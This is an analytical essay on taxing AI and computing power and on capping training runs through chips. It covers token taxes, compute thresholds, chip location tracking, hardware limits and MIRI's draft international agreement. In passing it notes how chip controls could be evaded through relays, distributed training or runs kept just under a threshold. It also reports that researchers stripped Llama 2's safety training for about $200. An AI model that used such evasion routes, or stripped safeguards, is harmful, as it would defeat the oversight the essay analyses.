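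Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution would rather tax all capital more heavily, according to Leddy. Casar replies, in the interview on TaxProf Blog, that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from a direct tax on AI grows with the problem it is meant to address. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, adds that the corporate income tax already fails to capture the profits of large multinational companies.

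### Slowing the loss of jobs

Johnson and Casar also want the tax to slow automation, so that workers have time to adjust. This argument assumes that AI displaces people faster than they can find other work, that the price of computing affects the pace of displacement, and that a tax would discourage replacing workers more than it would discourage useful tools.

The second assumption holds only in some jobs. Suppose an office worker costs a company $80,000 a year, and an AI agent could do the same work with 500 million tokens. At the higher pair of prices above, the tokens cost about $2,700, and Cuban's tax adds $250. The company would replace the worker with or without the tax. If the work took 10 billion tokens, they would cost about $54,500 and the tax would add $5,000, which could lead the company to keep a worker who cost $57,000. A modest tax saves only the jobs that AI can do for slightly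 less than a person costs. To save most of the others, the tax would have to multiply the price of AI many times.

The third assumption is doubtful too. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive, and that a tax on computing treats both uses alike. A hospital that used AI to read more scans with the same staff would pay as much per token as a call centre that used it to dismiss workers. Casar's rule for open models is meant to make this distinction, but his tax on commercial models does not.

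ITIF goes further and says that AI is very unlikely to cause mass unemployment, because at most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk. That estimate depends on what AI could do at the time it was made, and systems have been improving quickly. Casar's bill responds sensibly to the uncertainty with a tax rate that starts low and rises only if unemployment does. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax would raise little money if the predictions of job losses are wrong.

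### Putting a price on the risks

A government could also tax AI as it might tax pollution, by setting the tax equal to the value of the expected harm. Sammet and Wale apply this idea to large training runs, which they think could produce dangerous systems.

The expected harm of a training run is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a run had a one in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 million, a negligible sum for a large developer. At one in a thousand, it would be $1 billion, the figure that Sammet and Wale chose for GPT-3. Nobody can estimate these odds to within a factor of a thousand, so this method can justify either a trivial tax or a prohibitive one.

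The comparison with pollution also has a flaw, which a reader of their post pointed out. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so a price per litre of petrol works well. The harm from training runs probably doesn't add up that way, because a thousand small models may create almost no danger, while one run that passes some unknown threshold may create a great deal. If harm jumps at a certain size, a limit on the size of runs protects people better than a price, because a rich company can pay the price and train the model anyway.

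A general compute tax fits the argument even less well, because it would charge weather forecasters and film studios for a danger that comes from a few laboratories. Albrecht adds that computing may also benefit outsiders, since companies learn from each other's models and chipmakers improve with practice. Under the same theory, such benefits call for a subsidy. He doesn't recommend one because he doubts that anyone can measure such effects, and that doubt also applies to the case for a tax.

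### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

The main theoretical objection to taxing computing power comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should not tax the goods that businesses use to make other goods. It should let businesses produce as cheaply as they can, then raise money by taxing what people earn and buy.

Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of labour or $90 of computing. It chooses computing and saves $10. A 25 per cent tax raises the cost of computing to $112.50, so the company switches to labour. The job now uses $10 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. If the government taxed the finished product instead, the company would still use the cheaper method, leaving $10 that could be used to compensate the worker.

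In a 2026 Brookings paper, Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They are more sympathetic to a tax on AI services that exempts businesses. Albrecht says such a tax would be an ordinary sales tax. He also warns that a tax on an input compounds along the supply chain, though for AI the compounding would be modest. If a 3 per cent tax on data centre receipts and Casar's 3 per cent tax on AI revenue both applied, an AI company that passed on the full cost of both would raise its prices by about 5 per cent.

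The Diamond–Mirrlees result assumes that the activity does no harm to third parties, so it doesn't address the argument about risk. It also assumes that the government can tax pure profits or that there are none, and Nvidia's margins show that there are some. Finally, it assumes that the government can set separate tax rates for different kinds of work.

Governments tax income without knowing which workers a machine has hurt. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied this case in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* and concluded that a robot tax makes sense while the workers who trained for routine jobs are still working. The tax raises demand for their labour, which narrows the gap between their pay and that of other workers. Once they have retired and younger people have chosen other careers, the best tax is zero. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also found a case for taxing robots, but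 only at a few per cent, and showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads. Both studies are about robots, and AI may affect a wider range of jobs, including ones that young people are still training for.

Albrecht's practical objection is that no one can define taxable compute. A narrow definition would let companies avoid the tax by relabelling their work, while a broad one would tax every laptop. The export rules show that this problem is real but does not make a tax unworkable. Officials have enforced a definition of data centre chips for years, but a tax threshold would tempt designers to make chips that fall just outside it, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20 under the export rules. A tax on revenue would avoid defining the chip, but someone would have to decide which revenue comes from AI.

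The studies of robots suggest that any tax should be small and temporary. Casar's rate comes close to that advice because it would fall when unemployment fell, but it would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, when companies could least afford it.

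## Limits on large AI training runs enforced through chips

No government limits the size of AI training runs. Most proposals to do so rely on chips for enforcement, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. A developer can pay a levy and continue training, but it can't pay to exceed a cap, so the cost of a cap depends on the value of the runs it prevents. Lighter measures, such as safety duties for large models and chips that report their location, would cost developers very little unless the measures delayed a release.

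Interest in such measures spread inside the AI companies in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Chips are an obvious candidate for such a tool. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the petition as a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signatories accept that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

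### Four properties of computing power

The standard case for governing AI through chips comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that four properties make computing power easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need big data centres that draw a lot of electricity.
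- It is excludable. Nobody can use a chip without access to it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

The largest training runs can still be detected by their power use. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a rough estimate for Anthropic's largest in early 2026, would occupy about 30,000 B300s for 90 days and draw more than 60 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 150 B300s for the same period and draw 0.3 megawatts, no more than many office buildings, so its power use would not reveal it.

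The export controls are the biggest test of excludability so far. They have kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of China, but traders still sell B300 servers there for several times the American price. At least eight Chinese smuggling networks have handled deals of more than $100 million each, according to the office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rounds's bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. A leak of a few per cent is tolerable for a trade policy, but it might not be for a ban on dangerous training runs.

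An inspector with access can measure compute easily. The UN (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location, and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favors a tax on tokens but says that operations may be easier to audit. Measuring compute is hard for everyone else because developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so outside estimates are often accurate only to an order of magnitude.

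The concentration of chip supply has weakened most. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below. It remains dominant outside China, but Huawei now supplies a large share of the accelerators in China. Sastry and colleagues had warned that denying chips to China would encourage it to build a separate supply chain, which would make AI harder to govern through compute. Export controls may therefore have made a later safety agreement more dependent on Beijing's cooperation.

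### Duties above a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must assess and reduce its risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, according to Georgetown University's CSET. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

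President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reporting on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. By comparison, the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 760 H100s.

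The EU code does not estimate the cost of compliance. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a "high-risk" system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year afterwards. That category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so these figures are only a rough guide for frontier models. If bringing a frontier model into compliance cost ten times as much, the $6 million would be 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs for the first half of 2026. For a smaller developer whose final training run cost $22 million and took a tenth of its research compute, it would be about 3 per cent of the research compute bill.

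Delaying a model can cost a developer far more than paperwork does. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full release. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, a model that brought in a tenth of the company's revenue would earn almost $600 million a month. Releasing it a month late would cost Anthropic less than that, because many customers would keep paying for an older model.

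A fixed threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that about 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The EU can raise or lower its threshold. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models, but it would stop covering a dangerous model once much larger ones appeared.

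*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against basing thresholds on training compute alone. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. But it is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model, and better algorithms quickly make any threshold out of date. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that size thresholds also give companies a reason to restructure around the cutoff. For example, a developer could stop a run just below the limit and use the remaining compute for further training that the rule did not count.

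None of these duties depends on chips for enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. A developer that refused could then lose its hardware, a harsher penalty than most fines. The paper assumes that compliance would be a small part of development costs, because anyone able to afford a run of 10²⁶ operations has ample resources. That assumption is reasonable for a run costing over $200 million, but less so for one at the EU's lower threshold.

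### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would make it harder to divert exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It is one of the three chip bills due to go into this year's defence bill.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit (text quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). ZDNet Korea reports that this version doesn't require location tracking or a remote off switch, and that Commerce can waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

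The strictest option requires the chip to answer a signal, or ping, from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, including the signal's travel time both ways, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it isn't in China. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network also causes delay. The chip must sign its answer with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

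The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The claim of infeasibility is still hard to sustain, because Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American government audits, as Eastland reports.

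The cost per chip should be small. Answering a ping takes almost no computing time, and an annual audit that cost $50,000 at a site with 1,000 chips would add less than 1 cent to each chip-hour. Low-cost audits may be weak, though. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

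Tracking a chip's location also does not reveal what it is computing. Tracking would help enforce export controls and show inspectors where to go, but a developer could train a model of any size on chips in their permitted locations.

### Chips that limit their own use

Sastry and colleagues describe ways for hardware to enforce a limit on training runs. One is to let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow links outside the group would make training very inefficient.

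Serving a finished model needs fewer chips than training it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would fit in the memory of 12 H200s, so a company could still run it under a limit of 16. The company might serve users more slowly, because operators often spread a model over more chips than it needs. It also could no longer move chips between training and serving. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Chips with limited links would make that more likely.

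Another idea is to store a licence on the chip that a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. A fault or an attack on the licensing system could therefore shut down data centres. If 100,000 H100s normally rent for $2.74 an hour and are in use 85 per cent of the time, a shutdown would lose their owners $5.6 million in rent a day. Sastry and colleagues think such a system may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

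Their most speculative proposal is for chips that start a large run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would stop a reckless developer from acting alone, but any party with a veto could block a harmless run for commercial or political reasons.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

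| Operations used in training | Rule | Approximate cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Under $22,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | $22,000 to $2.2m |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Over $2.2m |

The ban would cover models much smaller than today's leading ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so repeating that run would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

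Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a quarter of peak speed, they take about a month to perform 10²² operations and eight years to perform 10²⁴, so the limit on chips is consistent with the limits on training. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and informants, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would initially need physical access, because monitoring built into chips is not yet reliable.

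Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with countries disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as it takes to make more capable AI safe, possibly decades. They acknowledge that it would mean going without useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They say neither the United States nor China is currently willing to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency measures.

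Much of the financial loss would fall on chip owners. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and internal use, and the agreement would forbid much of this. If the cap removed half of all demand for computing while the number of chips stayed the same, rents would fall by about 45 per cent at ITIF's elasticity of 1.15. An H100 that had rented for $2.74 an hour would then bring in about $1.50, less than the $2.21 its owner needs to earn a 10 per cent return in the earlier worked example. Companies that only used existing models would pay less, while cloud companies and their lenders would lose heavily.

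### A cap compared with a levy

The table shows how different measures would affect a developer that plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The last column converts cost into time with the earlier formula, again assuming threefold progress a year. For a cap, it uses the ratio of planned to permitted operations.

| Measure | Cost of the largest run allowed, at $2.50 per chip-hour before any levy | Wait before an allowed run matches the planned one |
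|---|---|---|
| None | $560m | None |
| 25% levy on hardware, full pass-through | $670m | None if the developer pays, two months if it can't |
| Cap of 10²⁶ operations | $280m | 8 months |
| Cap of 10²⁵ operations | $28m | 2.7 years |
| Cap of 10²⁴ operations | $2.8m | 4.8 years |

The levy costs the developer $110 million, most of which goes to the government. Under a cap, the developer spends less on computing and the government receives nothing, but the developer and its customers lose the value of the better model the developer would have trained. That value could be many times the price of the run. If the model would have been dangerous, however, the cap could leave everyone else better off.

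A levy would have to be very large to have the same effect as a tight cap. If the elasticity of 1.15 held for very large changes, the price of computing would have to rise about 100-fold to make a developer cut a run from 2 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. Nobody has measured demand at such prices, which are far beyond any tariff or tax under discussion. Developers also disagree about the danger, and a levy is least likely to stop those who think it is small. Gan cites a 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short for this reason.

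A levy is easier to introduce than a cap because one country can collect it without its rivals' agreement, while a cap in one country puts its developers at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A worldwide cap restricts all developers equally, which is why the signatories of the July petition asked for an international effort.

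In Gan's model of a regulated laboratory, when research slows, customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research would have freed up when it finished. The loss is smaller if customers could have used little of that computing power. Using Anthropic's accounts, Gan finds that customers would lose less if compute for safety work were taken from research than if it were taken from the services they use. The model relies on an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

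### How long a cap could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both sides keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the paused leader if it resumed at the start, but less than six if it resumed after two years. Countries must spend more on monitoring as the time they have to respond to cheating shrinks.

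In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The payoffs are assumptions, so these figures aren't forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible and presents a problem for any pause meant to last decades. A chip tax could give countries longer to respond if it slowed the growth in the number of chips.

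Better algorithms would weaken a cap on training compute even if everyone complied. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations could, in under five years, train a model as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ today. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models would still need the most compute, so they would still come from a few companies that regulators can watch. That argument supports requirements for the largest developers, because regulators can raise the threshold over time, but it doesn't help a ban meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability.

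MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Limiting compute would probably not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements in algorithms and found that even limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. So the five-year estimate is probably not far too short, unless governments also control research. Those controls would be the hardest part of the agreement to reconcile with academic freedom, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

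### Scattered chips and cheap uses

Training no longer has to happen in one building, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that new methods might let developers train large models across separate sites, which are harder to detect than a single big data centre. If a developer linked groups of 16 H100s, MIRI's limit, without losing efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year would need about 80 groups and $40 million of hardware. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ in the same time would need 1,600 groups and $800 million. Slow connections between sites would raise these figures.

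*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that regulations must be designed to detect distributed training networks. A chip registry is the natural defence, since the developer in the example would still need 1,280 unregistered chips. But smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips into China in 2024, over a hundred times as many, so a registry would have to be much harder to evade than export controls have been.

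Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers with one GPU removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for about $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that other policies must handle such cases, and recommend compute controls mainly for large general-purpose models.

Developers are also getting better results from models after training by letting them compute for longer on each question. A cap on training does not cover this computation, and the California report lists the shift towards inference as another weakness of training thresholds. Scher and colleagues see the shift as a reason to act early, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor everyone able to run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

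### Privacy and power

Monitoring chip use could expose trade secrets, military work and personal data. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware and small computing jobs, and would identify only customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, so some checks don't require access to the customer's data. In future, chips might let an inspector confirm that a training run obeyed the rules without learning anything else about it.

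Governments that distrust each other may want to check more than a model's total operations or the split between training and inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that these checks alone would be sufficient. Each additional check makes cheating harder but also reveals more to a rival's inspectors, so the two countries most able to enforce a cap have the most reason to limit inspections.

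Control over chips would also give governments power over much of the economy. Officials could use it to punish critics, and companies could lobby to have it used against competitors. Sastry and colleagues want legal limits on what regulators can demand, court review, and a reassessment of each threshold at least once a year. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligent AI, perhaps one to ten of them, could hold more power than any regulator. Their reply is persuasive only to readers who think such AI is likely soon.

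A cap would favour companies that already have large models, even if officials applied it fairly. MIRI's draft lets people keep using models that took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, but bans new ones of that size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling theirs, and no newcomer could legally train a competitor from scratch until algorithms improved. The three companies could raise their prices without spending anything on the next model. A government could recover some of the extra profit by taxing their revenue, so a cap might need a levy alongside it.
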